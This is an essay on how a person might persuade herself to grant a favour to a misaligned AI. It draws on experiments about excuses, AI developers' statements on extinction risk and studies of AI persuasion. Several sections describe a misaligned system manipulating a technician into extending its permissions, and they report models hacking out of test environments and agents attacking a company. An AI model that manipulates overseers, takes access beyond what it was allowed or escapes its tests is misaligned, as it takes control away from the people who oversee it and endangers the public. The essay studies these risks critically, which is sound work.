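Rafael Di Tella and colleagues (2015) measured self-serving beliefs directly, in an experiment that Ahumada and her co-authors also repeated. Some people could take up to eight tokens from a partner, and others only two. The partner could accept a side payment that made everybody's tokens worth less, but did not know how many tokens the other person could take, so that limit was no evidence of what the partner had done. Yet people who could take up to eight tokens were 32.5 percentage points more likely to believe that their partner had accepted the side payment than those who could take only two. In the replication the difference was 22.5 points, just short of statistical significance.

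In the original experiment, people who could take more also thought worse of the partners in the room as a group, by about 15 points. In the replication, the difference was only 3 points. Ahumada and her co-authors suggest that people distort their beliefs only as much as they need to, and that participants needed to think badly only of the person they were taking from. If the technician does the same, her general views about AI will be a poor guide to how she acts. She could believe that misaligned systems are very dangerous and still persuade herself that this particular favour is harmless.

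### When uncertainty makes people careful

Uncertainty can also make people behave better. *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behavior* (Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes doubt about whether a bad outcome will happen from doubt about how badly it would affect somebody. For example, a man with a cough who is deciding whether to go to work may not know whether he would infect a colleague, or whether that colleague would have a mild cold or end up in hospital. In a series of seven studies, which *A dual-process approach to prosocial behavior under COVID-19 uncertainty* summarises, doubt about whether the outcome would happen made people less considerate, as earlier research would suggest, while doubt about how badly it would affect somebody made them more considerate.

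Exley's students were uncertain only about whether the Red Cross would get the money, since they knew the amount. This may be why her results differ in direction from those of Kappes and his co-authors. A chance that nothing will happen gives people a harmless outcome to think about. But when they don't know how vulnerable the other person is, they may think of someone frail and act accordingly.

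The experiments also differ in other ways, and in theory, uncertainty can make people more or less generous even if nobody is making excuses. Freundt (2017) explains that a risky gift is worth less to a recipient who dislikes risk, which makes giving less rewarding. But the risky gift also leaves that recipient worse off than a guaranteed one would, so a giver who dislikes inequality may give more to compensate.

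The technician faces both kinds of doubt, since she doesn't know whether the favour would lead to a takeover or what a takeover would do to people. If Kappes and his co-authors are right, thinking about the second question will make her more careful than thinking about the first.

### Does moral disengagement cause anything?

People who use a risk as an excuse seem to be doing what Bandura called minimising consequences, but most research on his theory relies on questionnaires rather than experiments like these. The best-known questionnaire, from 1996, has 32 statements, four for each of Bandura's eight ways of disengaging morally. One of those about consequences is "It is okay to tell small lies because they don't really do any harm." The more a child agrees with the statements, the higher the score. *Moral Disengagement*, a set of teaching notes on the evidence, says researchers used this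 questionnaire to study bullying among 10-to-15-year-olds.

High scores go with bad behaviour, as Boardley and Kavussanu found in 2007 with a version of the scale for sport. *Advancing the study of moral disengagement* calls disengagement one of the main antecedents of unethical conduct, but a correlation can't show that the excuse came before the conduct. A boy who has bullied someone has a reason to agree afterwards that it did no harm. Or he may sincerely believe it, in which case he has no self-reproach to avoid. Many honest people would also accept the statement about small lies, because some small lies are harmless.

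The questionnaire is even less informative about minimising consequences in particular. Boardley and Kavussanu found that a single factor could account for the answers to all the statements. A high score may therefore reflect a general readiness to accept excuses, or a general tolerance of bad behaviour, with no special role for any one excuse. Researchers also use "moral disengagement" both for a lasting tendency and for what someone does on a particular occasion. The questionnaire measures the tendency, but we want to know what the technician will do tonight.

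#### Ranking principles

Dahl and Waltzer (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Moral disengagement as a psychological construct*. They think people reason about moral principles when they decide, and that these principles conflict in complicated situations. Nearly everyone believes in keeping promises, not lying and not harming others, but most people also think it is sometimes right to break one of these rules to follow another. Someone who does so is still acting on a moral principle, but an observer who ranks the principles differently may call it disengagement.

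Dahl and Waltzer begin their review with Edward Snowden, who broke his promises of secrecy in 2013 by leaking documents from the US National Security Agency. Whether people describe his talk of the public interest as an excuse or as his reason can depend on whether they think he was right. A theory is not much use as psychology if we have to decide whether he was right before we can use it to describe his thinking.

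This is a serious problem for the questionnaires, but much less so for the experiments. Principles don't usually apply only when following them earns someone money. If Exley's students had thought it wrong to gamble with donations, they should have marked down the risky donation as heavily when the alternative was a certain donation as when it was money for themselves. It is also hard to find a principle on which someone should share fairly when she can see the amounts, but leave them hidden when she has that option. Because the researchers decided who had an excuse available, excuses that people thought of afterwards can't fully explain the rise in selfish choices.

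These results support Bandura's idea that people behave worse when they have an excuse. They don't show that the excuse works by preventing self-reproach, though the meta-analysis *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) found evidence consistent with people protecting a good opinion of themselves. Dahl and Waltzer's account also remains plausible for many real decisions in which principles conflict. It fits the technician less well, because extending the permission keeps no promise and protects no one. For it to apply, she would need to believe she owed something to the system itself.

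### An error or an excuse?

If the technician has misjudged the total, she will probably refuse the favour once she sees that it adds 8,200 expected deaths. If she wanted an excuse, the calculation takes away only that one, and she will probably look for another. She might say that the danger is years away or that a colleague would have agreed anyway. Or she might decide that the added risk is really one in ten billion, not one in a million.

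No one appears to have tested this directly. In VoxEU's *Excusing selfishness in charitable giving*, Exley suggests that some people may seek out or avoid information about charities in order to find excuses, but leaves the question for future research. The evidence on whether the same people use different excuses is mixed. Exley found that students who avoided information also marked down risky donations more than generous students did. Ahumada and her co-authors found no such link in their replication, or when they classified Exley's students more simply. Most people may have one favourite excuse and give in when they lose it. But Ahumada and her co-authors point out that people may also be unwilling to use several excuses in a short time in front of the same observer, whereas the technician has no observer.

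Someone who changes arguments may be honest, since delay and replaceability can be legitimate reasons to lower the estimate, and a person corrected on one point may sincerely move on to the next. A more revealing test would be to ask the technician beforehand how much risk a stranger at another company may impose on her and her family to avoid refusing a similar request. If she would allow the stranger a risk of one in a billion but allows herself one in a million, a mistake about large numbers can't explain the difference, because she would make the same mistake in both cases.

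Both explanations can be true. She may honestly misjudge the total and then avoid checking it because the answer suits her. According to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a person can maintain a biased belief much more easily when all her peers share it. If everyone on her team calls such risks negligible, she is unlikely to hear the figure of 8,200 from them.

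## What AI developers say about the risk they add to

The technician is imaginary, and no one appears to have interviewed real people in her position. The closest observable group is the staff of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Many of these employees say publicly that the technology could kill everyone, and most of those who say so continue to build it.

Unlike helpers, most developers intend to prevent a takeover, and many think their own work makes one less likely. They also mostly worry about systems that don't exist yet, whereas the technician knows that the system in front of her is misaligned. A developer who concluded that her work raised the chance of a takeover by a misaligned AI and still carried on would be a helper. But the developers who have spoken out and stayed don't describe their work that way.

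### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He said that staff at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood the risks but felt locked in a race because they thought no rival would act as responsibly. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

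Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported him and stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks wrote that the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they tend to be, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports.

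Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in a video that the chance of AI leading to human extinction was at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters story in The Standard. In October Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind, put the chance at one in three within ten years, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026).

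In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about the pace of development. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* says the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Signing was much easier than resigning, since the letter asked governments to act and didn't commit anyone to stop working.

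The warnings are probably sincere, though critics told Axios that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. That motive is hard to believe of Coxon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan also seems unlikely to be an attempt to promote it.

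The figures are much less reliable. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that a personal probability for an unprecedented event isn't a measurement, and that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan describes, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but 10 percent when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI. If both questions were about the same outcome, the second answer should have been no higher, because losing control is only one way to reach it.

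Hubinger also said that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. His 10 percent therefore doesn't tell us what the technician's system might do tonight. Still, a figure commits him to more than a vague phrase would. Google DeepMind's chief AI officer said that the odds of AI wiping out humanity are "not zero" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*), which someone could say even if they believed the chance was one in ten billion.

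### Bostrom's operation

Some developers think the benefits are worth the risk. According to a commentary published by NDTV, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25 percent, but also promises a world without poverty or disease. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped spread the fear of AI takeover, has since worked out when such a risk would be worth taking for people alive today.

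Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die on the operating table, but without surgery she will die soon anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if everyone's yearly risk of death stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises average life expectancy when

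(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true if x is below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

The formula compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom then considers waiting for safety research to lower the risk. In most of his scenarios the best delay is at most a few years, though it can be much longer if the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. He often favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing before deployment, because he expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system.

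The harm from a delay is simpler to measure in deaths than in years of life. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. The table shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save, on average, as many people as die during the delay.

| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Reduction in risk needed to match them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points |
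| 5 years | 310 million | 3.8 percentage points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 percentage points |

By this calculation, someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should accept a ten-year delay if it would cut the risk to 2 percent, but not if it would cut it only to 5 percent. The calculation assumes that superintelligence would end all deaths on the day of its launch, which strengthens the case for launching sooner.

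Time discounting makes a distant takeover seem less serious to the technician, but in Bostrom's basic model it favours a later launch, because the extra centuries of life come long after the danger and so are discounted more. It can instead favour an earlier launch if life after a successful one would be much better as well as longer.

In his analysis, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Commenting on the version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* posted to the online forum LessWrong, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that this is the correct stance or the one he would endorse overall. Anyone who also cares about future generations has far more to lose from extinction and much less to lose from a delay. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, so a developer who cites the 97 percent as a reason to keep going is claiming more than Bostrom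 does.

Another LessWrong post, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, objects, much as Häggström does, that people who keep accepting such gambles will almost certainly go extinct eventually. A commenter replies that a successful superintelligence could make the world permanently safe, so launching it would be one gamble rather than the first of many. That is a reasonable answer if the first superintelligence is aligned, but it doesn't apply to a company that takes a new risk with each model leading up to it.

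Developers know Bostrom's argument. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter (*Import AI 445*).

### Patients who were not asked

A company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for 8.2 billion people, unlike a heart patient who decides for herself whether to have an operation. Coxon said companies shouldn't make this decision alone, and the NDTV commentary likewise suggests that it deserves a more democratic process.

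A developer could reply that doctors operate on unconscious patients without asking them when the operation is clearly in their interest. But governments can ask voters, who, unlike those patients, are able to answer. According to the commentary, two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. This makes it harder to presume that people would agree to Bostrom's operation, though it isn't a vote on it.

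The same launch date would not be in everyone's interest either. Bostrom says old and sick people gain most from an early launch, while young and healthy people have time to wait for a safer one. Even on Frick's view, which judges a risk by what each person could expect beforehand, a healthy 20-year-old might reasonably object to a date that suits her grandmother. Some people would also reject a gamble that raises their life expectancy. Bostrom himself says few people would toss a coin to either die at once or double their remaining years, even with a modest bonus added for winning.

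A developer's willingness to risk her own life on AI is poor evidence that the gamble is fair to others or good for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity to accept, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept even more.

### Learning from dangerous systems

Another reason to keep building is that safety researchers may need the most advanced models. The NDTV commentary compares AI to a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't really test without going to space. If certain faults in a misaligned system appear only once it is very capable, researchers who work with weaker systems won't find them in time.

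This is a good reason for Hubinger to want access to advanced models, but less clearly a reason for someone to do Coxon's old job of making the models more capable. Researchers can also study a model without selling it or hurrying to build its successor. Bostrom expects rapid progress only if a company pauses once it has the system, and he warns that safety tests are of little use unless the people in charge let the results change their decisions. On 28 August, according to Nolan, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The month before, its agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

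Testing is also risky. Marks pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked out of secure test environments and into real companies, although no one had asked them to. A model dangerous enough to need studying may also endanger people outside the test.

### Someone worse would build it

Marks says that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and partly for fear of "less responsible" competitors. This is the technician's excuse that someone else would do the job anyway, but it is stronger when the replacement would do more harm. Suppose a careful company would add 3 percentage points to the risk of extinction by building superintelligence, and a careless one would add 5. If one of them is certain to build it, the careful company prevents 164 million expected deaths by building it first.

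That benefit disappears if racing makes the careful company careless. If the company would add 6 points of risk when rushed, leaving the field to its rival would be better for humanity. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners.

Every company can also tell itself that it is the responsible one, and they can't all be right. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, says senior people at the companies have "convinced themselves that they are the good guys". Coxon sensed "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pressing ahead. In Di Tella's experiment, people who could take more from a partner believed worse things about that partner. A company that gains by racing has a similar reason to think badly of its rivals, although some of them may really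 be reckless.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another. "They could just stop unilaterally," he told Reuters. Recent events partly support him, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some training, and OpenAI has also held back a new model. But these steps were limited, and a company that stopped for years would probably lose its staff and investors to rivals. The argument about rivals is therefore serious, but a company that uses it to explain why it can't slow down should also work for an agreement that would bind every company.

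### Does doubt lessen the fault?

Suppose a developer works on making models more capable at the company she trusts most. She thinks this lowers the risk of catastrophe on balance, but she puts a 25 percent chance on its being a horrible mistake. If her work lowers the risk by a when she is right and raises it by b when she is wrong, the expected change in the risk is

0.25 × b − 0.75 × a

Her work adds risk on average if b is more than three times a. She can't decide whether to stay from the 25 percent alone, because a mistake might do far more harm than her success would do good.

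People who think a developer is less to blame for meaning well, even if her work turns out to be a mistake, can point out that we usually judge character partly by what someone believed she was doing. A developer who sincerely believes she is making the world safer shows a smaller failure of character than a tobacco executive who sells cigarettes knowing that they kill, even if her work proves far more harmful.

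Others find this much too lenient. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, and superintelligence could kill 8 billion. Good intentions don't remove all responsibility. Someone who works for a company in good faith and then learns that it has swindled its customers ought to help put things right. The law sometimes holds a manufacturer liable for a harmful product even if it followed every safety procedure. AI developers also can't easily plead ignorance, because their own chief executives have warned of the danger.

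The swindled customers can get their money back, but nobody could make amends for human extinction, so any responsibility the developer has must affect what she does beforehand. She should try to find out whether she is wrong, and decide in advance what evidence would make her leave. Her uncertainty is a real excuse if she has done this honestly, but if she uses it as a reason not to look, she resembles the people in the experiment by Dana and his co-authors who didn't click the button and took the $6.

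Her defenders may say, probably correctly, that most people fail to examine unwelcome arguments about their work. But she has more reason than most to examine them, because her work could contribute to everyone's death.

### Risks outside the job

Developers of more ordinary AI products may never estimate the largest risks. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers for *The Perils of Agency*. The developers build AI agents, which use tools and take several steps towards a goal with little supervision. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their own product and explained the order.

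The developers prioritized risks that could make the agent perform badly, cause failures in use, put off customers or break regulations. They were less motivated to address risks that fell outside the product's goals or their own responsibilities. One developer gave low priority to the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map". Of the 35 developers, 22 mentioned the extra engineering that safeguards require, and 12 said that safeguards could make an agent perform less well.

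Fifteen developers described having limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or lay outside what they saw as their job. One said regulatory concerns were "not really my concern". This can be a sensible division of labour if somebody else deals with the risk. But another developer's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw that the team responsible for it didn't consider a priority.

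Lee and colleagues studied a single company and didn't ask about AI takeover, so their results are weak evidence about Hubinger's colleagues. They chose people who had already worked on reducing risks, and other developers may pay even less attention to those risks. The interviews suggest that a person can neglect a harm because they regard it as another team's job, even if they never judged it small. The technician could do the same if she thinks only the security team should worry about what the system does with its access.

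### Judging the danger by intuition

Developers who think about a takeover have no established method for measuring its probability, so they rely partly on intuition. Intuition responds poorly to differences of several orders of magnitude, and this scope insensitivity could distort their judgment. A developer might treat a system that could kill everyone as only somewhat more worrying than one that could shut down a bank.

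However, most experiments on scope insensitivity measure how much people would give to prevent a harm, not how likely they think it is. Scope insensitivity therefore better explains why someone would do too little about a 10 percent risk than why she would estimate the risk at 10 percent when it was really 1 or 50 percent.

Other biases could affect the estimate itself. In 1975, Ellen Langer described the illusion of control, in which people expect to succeed more often than the odds justify. This bias would be dangerous in someone judging whether she can control an AI system. People also tend to think they are less likely than others to get cancer or have a car accident. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of 208 experiments found that people come to like things they see repeatedly, so developers may grow to trust a system just by working with it every day.

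All of these would make developers underestimate the danger, but apparently no one has tested whether they lower developers' estimates of takeover risk. There is probably also a bias in the other direction. People who already fear AI are more likely to choose safety research, as Hubinger and Marks did, so safety researchers' estimates may be higher than those of equally well-informed colleagues.

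### Ten percent of the whole, and one person's share

A 10 percent chance of AI killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 million expected deaths. A developer who openly gives this estimate isn't rounding the risk down to zero. But the 10 percent is the risk from everyone's work combined, and her decision to stay or leave depends on Δp, the risk that her own work adds. None of the public statements from September includes an estimate of Δp. It could be negative for an alignment researcher whose work makes an AI takeover less likely.

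Suppose the whole 10 percent comes from the work of 10,000 people. Their average share is then 82,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as the technician's favour adds. If one of them is 99 percent sure that the company would replace her with somebody equally good, her share falls to 820. She can therefore believe the danger is terrible and still feel that her job hardly matters. She might be right, since companies do replace people, and some employees' work makes no difference to how soon a dangerous system arrives. But she needs evidence about her own job to know that, and she has an incentive not to examine it too closely. Nolan reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

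The argument that a replacement would do the same work also leaves out how a resignation affects other people. Anthropic can presumably hire someone else to do pretraining, but Coxon's resignation led two of his senior colleagues to say publicly what he said many people at the companies would admit only in private. Neither of them resigned, and this may have no effect on the risk in the end. But a developer who thinks of herself as replaceable would probably not have predicted that her colleagues would speak out.

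## How someone helping a misaligned AI could judge the harm negligible

The technician may discount the number of victims, the probability and the delay all at once. A simple model shows what happens if she does. It measures how bad the favour feels to her, with the certain death of one stranger tonight counting as 1:

felt harm = w(Δp) × N^α × d

Here w(Δp) is the weight she gives to a chance of Δp, N^α is the value she places on preventing N deaths, and d is the weight she gives to a delayed harm. For a chance of one in a million, the formula from prospect theory gives a weight of 0.000072. Hyperbolic discounting with k at 0.1 gives a takeover in ten years a weight of 0.5. The takeover kills everyone, so N is again 8.2 billion. If α is 0.6, N^α is about 888,000. Multiplying that by 0.000072 gives 64, and halving it for the delay gives 32, so the favour feels as bad as 32 certain deaths.

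The model is only an illustration, and its values are assumptions. The studies behind those values tested different people on different things, often small sums of money, and no one has measured all three discounts in the same person. Multiplying the discounts also assumes that someone who is numb to large numbers treats probability and delay like anyone else, which may be false.

The table repeats the calculation for three values of α. It also shows the added risk at which the favour would feel as bad as one death, and the expected number of deaths at that risk.

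| α | Felt harm of the favour, in deaths | Added risk that feels as bad as one death | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 1 in 7,500 | 1.1 million |
| 0.6 | 32 | 1 in 150 million | 54 |
| 0.9 | 30,000 | 1 in 3 trillion | 0.003 |

The favour adds 8,200 expected deaths in every row. Expected deaths reach one at a risk of one in 8 billion, but with α at 0.3, the technician would not feel that the harm had reached one death until the risk was about a million times higher.

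Insensitivity to numbers can therefore be enough to make the harm seem tiny, even to someone who exaggerates its probability 72-fold. If she is only mildly insensitive (α = 0.9), the exaggeration outweighs the insensitivity, and the favour alarms her more than 8,200 certain deaths would alarm someone who counted every death equally. The two errors cancel out when α is about 0.84.

Published estimates of α vary too widely to show which of these people she is. They range from 0.02, for birds in oil ponds, to 0.99, for war deaths presented per day. The model gives a felt harm of 0.00006 deaths with the first value and about 235,000 deaths with the second.

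Delay makes little difference by comparison. A ten-year delay halves the felt harm, but so does lowering α by 0.03. If the technician says she agreed because a takeover is years away, the delay itself probably didn't make the harm feel small, though she may also believe someone will prevent the takeover in the meantime.

Correcting only how she weighs the probability would make her less careful. If she gave one in a million its true weight and α stayed at 0.6, the felt harm would fall from 32 deaths to 0.4. If a company trained its staff to think accurately about small chances but not about large numbers, they might become more willing to grant such requests.

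Even a felt harm of 0.03 deaths isn't obviously negligible. By the same weighting formula, a 1-in-130 chance of killing one stranger tonight would feel about as bad, and few people would take that chance to avoid an awkward refusal. She probably needs a lower α or a further discount to agree without hesitation. For example, if she is 90 percent sure a colleague would agree anyway, the felt harm falls to about 0.007. If she rounds the added risk down to zero, the felt harm is zero whatever α is.

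A low α also makes no sense as a considered view. With α at 0.3, the certain death of everyone alive counts as much as only about 940 separate deaths, so she would have to prefer it to a thousand fatal accidents on different days. Nobody who compared the two would choose everyone's death, but there is no such comparison in the system's message to her.

### Her family and her reward

In nearly all the experiments, participants were in no danger themselves, but the technician and her family could die in a takeover. Suppose she minds her own death and the deaths of four relatives each a thousand times as much as a stranger's. With the same probability weight and delay as before, those five deaths add 5 × 1,000 × 0.000036, or 0.18, to the felt harm. If α is 0.3, that is more than five times what she feels about the rest of humanity. So if she is very numb to large numbers, concern for herself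 and her family may be most of what restrains her, provided she considers those five deaths at all.

People's usual optimism about their own safety would reassure her less about a takeover than about car accidents. A driver can believe that crashes happen to other people, but nobody can be safer than average in a catastrophe that kills everyone, so she would have to be optimistic about the takeover itself. If she expects many people to survive a takeover, however, she can imagine that her family will be among them. She might even expect the system to spare those who helped it, although a misaligned system would have little reason to do so once it no longer needed them.

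Her reward, the relief of not having to refuse, is also immediate, whereas the experiments usually paid people at about the time the harm occurred. She will probably never learn whether the favour made any difference. In the model, the delay only doubles the weight of that relief relative to the harm. But the harm is also uncertain and hard to imagine, unlike the relief.

### When the system writes the request

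Researchers usually try to describe the harm in an experiment neutrally. The system asking for the favour has no reason to do that, and it chooses how to word the request. It could leave out the 8,200 expected deaths and write, truthfully, that the permission would last only until morning, that the company's reviewers put the added risk at one in a million, that two of her colleagues have extended similar permissions, and that many forecasters don't expect any AI to be capable of a takeover for years. Each of these facts could give her a different reason to discount the harm.

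AI systems are already good at this kind of conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several of them with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, people gave their opinion of a British policy, discussed it with an AI or a human, and gave their opinion again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to the debaters moved people's opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and talking to an AI moved them by about 13.

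The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words per message with no noticeable delay and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, with about 55 words per message and a delay of a minute and a half, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

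The last experiment measured people's actions rather than their opinions. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

Giving up 21 pence for a children's charity is very different from breaking a safety rule for a system one knows to be misaligned. Hackenburg and his co-authors didn't tell people whether they were talking to an AI, whereas the technician knows that she is. That difference may not matter, because they cite earlier work in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. But she also knows that the system is trying to persuade her, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports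 that a chatbot persuades people less when it discloses that it intends to persuade them. She should therefore be harder to persuade than the people in the experiments, though no one has measured by how much in a case like hers.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they found no effect on a new donation. This is reassuring about elections but not about the technician, because the system needs her to agree only once, before midnight.

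Looking for lies would give her limited protection. In the transparency study, 95.7 percent of the chatbot's claims passed an accuracy test, and inaccurate claims were not the main source of its influence. People in the experiments by Hackenburg and his co-authors were also poor at noticing false claims. How often a partner made false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought that partner had made things up.

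It is less clear whether the system would gain from knowing her personally. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which tailoring messages to a person's psychological profile made them much more persuasive, and another in which it had only a small effect. Keeping the exchange short seems a better defence than arguing, because the AI's advantage over human persuaders came from how much it could say. But a short exchange would not make her safe, since even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached debater.

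### How people respond to talk of extinction

A colleague might try to counter the system's message by warning her that everyone could die. Research on the public is mixed on whether this would work.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and some read none. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by only about a quarter of a point on five-point scales.

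In the largest of the three experiments, people reasonably thought existential catastrophes less likely than present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. But when asked to suppose that each had occurred, they rated the two kinds of harm as having about equal impact. This looks like scope insensitivity, since the death of everyone would include the loss of every job. However, people may see a difference that they can't show on a scale from 1 to 10, which leaves little room above a harm they already consider very serious.

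*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined which warnings make people want to act, for example by signing a petition. In the study, 1,063 American adults repeatedly saw four of 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk ranked last of six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

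Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test didn't compare them with a simpler one, that people think extinction is unlikely and care more about what they expect to happen. The test also measures only relative appeal, so a message that ranks last can still persuade some people.

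If the problem is a lack of personal connection, a colleague should talk to the technician about her children rather than about humanity. The model also supports this approach, since a person with a low α feels more about five relatives than about billions of strangers. The appeal would be honest, because the technician's children are among those at risk.

People who work with AI may react differently from the public. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One interviewee, whom they call Sergio, said in 2023 that words like "catastrophic" were too alarming for him and made him "switch off completely". If the technician reacts the same way, a more alarming warning will only make her stop listening sooner.

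Sergio's remark alone is weak evidence, since he may have been sceptical rather than frightened. He added that he couldn't take such talk seriously, and elsewhere he dismissed the description of AI as a coworker as largely a "marketing ploy". Interviewees more often placed responsibility elsewhere. One said that so many people build "bits on bits" of an AI system that no one is fully accountable for it, and a senior policy specialist described his role as giving others the information they needed to choose. The technician could think the same way about a permission that other people designed.

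The public has also become more willing to say it is worried. After a month of warnings from AI developers, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey from the same month in which 17 percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 46 percent saw a significant or moderate risk, but only 48 percent wanted to pause AI development.

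These polls are strong evidence that people can take extinction seriously, but present harms still worry them more. In a poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 65 percent for the loss of many jobs and 73 percent for hacking. Stating concern also doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. The technician could tell a pollster that she is very concerned about AI and extend the permission the same night.

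### Other reasons to help

She might also help for reasons that have nothing to do with numbness or a misjudged probability.

Someone helping a misaligned AI may not believe the danger is real. This is a common source of disagreement about AI risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covered what guests said in public, which may not be what convinced them.

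If the technician sincerely puts the added risk at one in a trillion, she may be wrong about the system, but she isn't discounting anything. If she thinks the favour adds no risk at all, she isn't knowingly raising the chance of a takeover, so she isn't a helper in the sense used here.

Or she may welcome AI rule. Two of the professionals interviewed by Anthis and colleagues came close to saying they would. One thought people probably needed something external to tell them what to do. The other said the most ethical course would be to perpetuate "fully sapient and sentient intelligence", which need not mean human intelligence. Neither man said he would help a misaligned system, and someone can want guidance from AI without wanting it to take control by force. But a person who thinks a takeover would be good has no harm to discount, unless she also expects it to kill people.

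Money gives her a reason to agree without making the harm any smaller. If the system found a way to offer her $1,000, she would get about 12 cents for each expected death. Hardly anyone would cause a death for 12 cents, however badly they needed money, so if she accepts, she must also be discounting the harm or avoiding the calculation. Concern for her own family might not stop her. If avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $10 to each of five people, protecting all of them is worth only $50.

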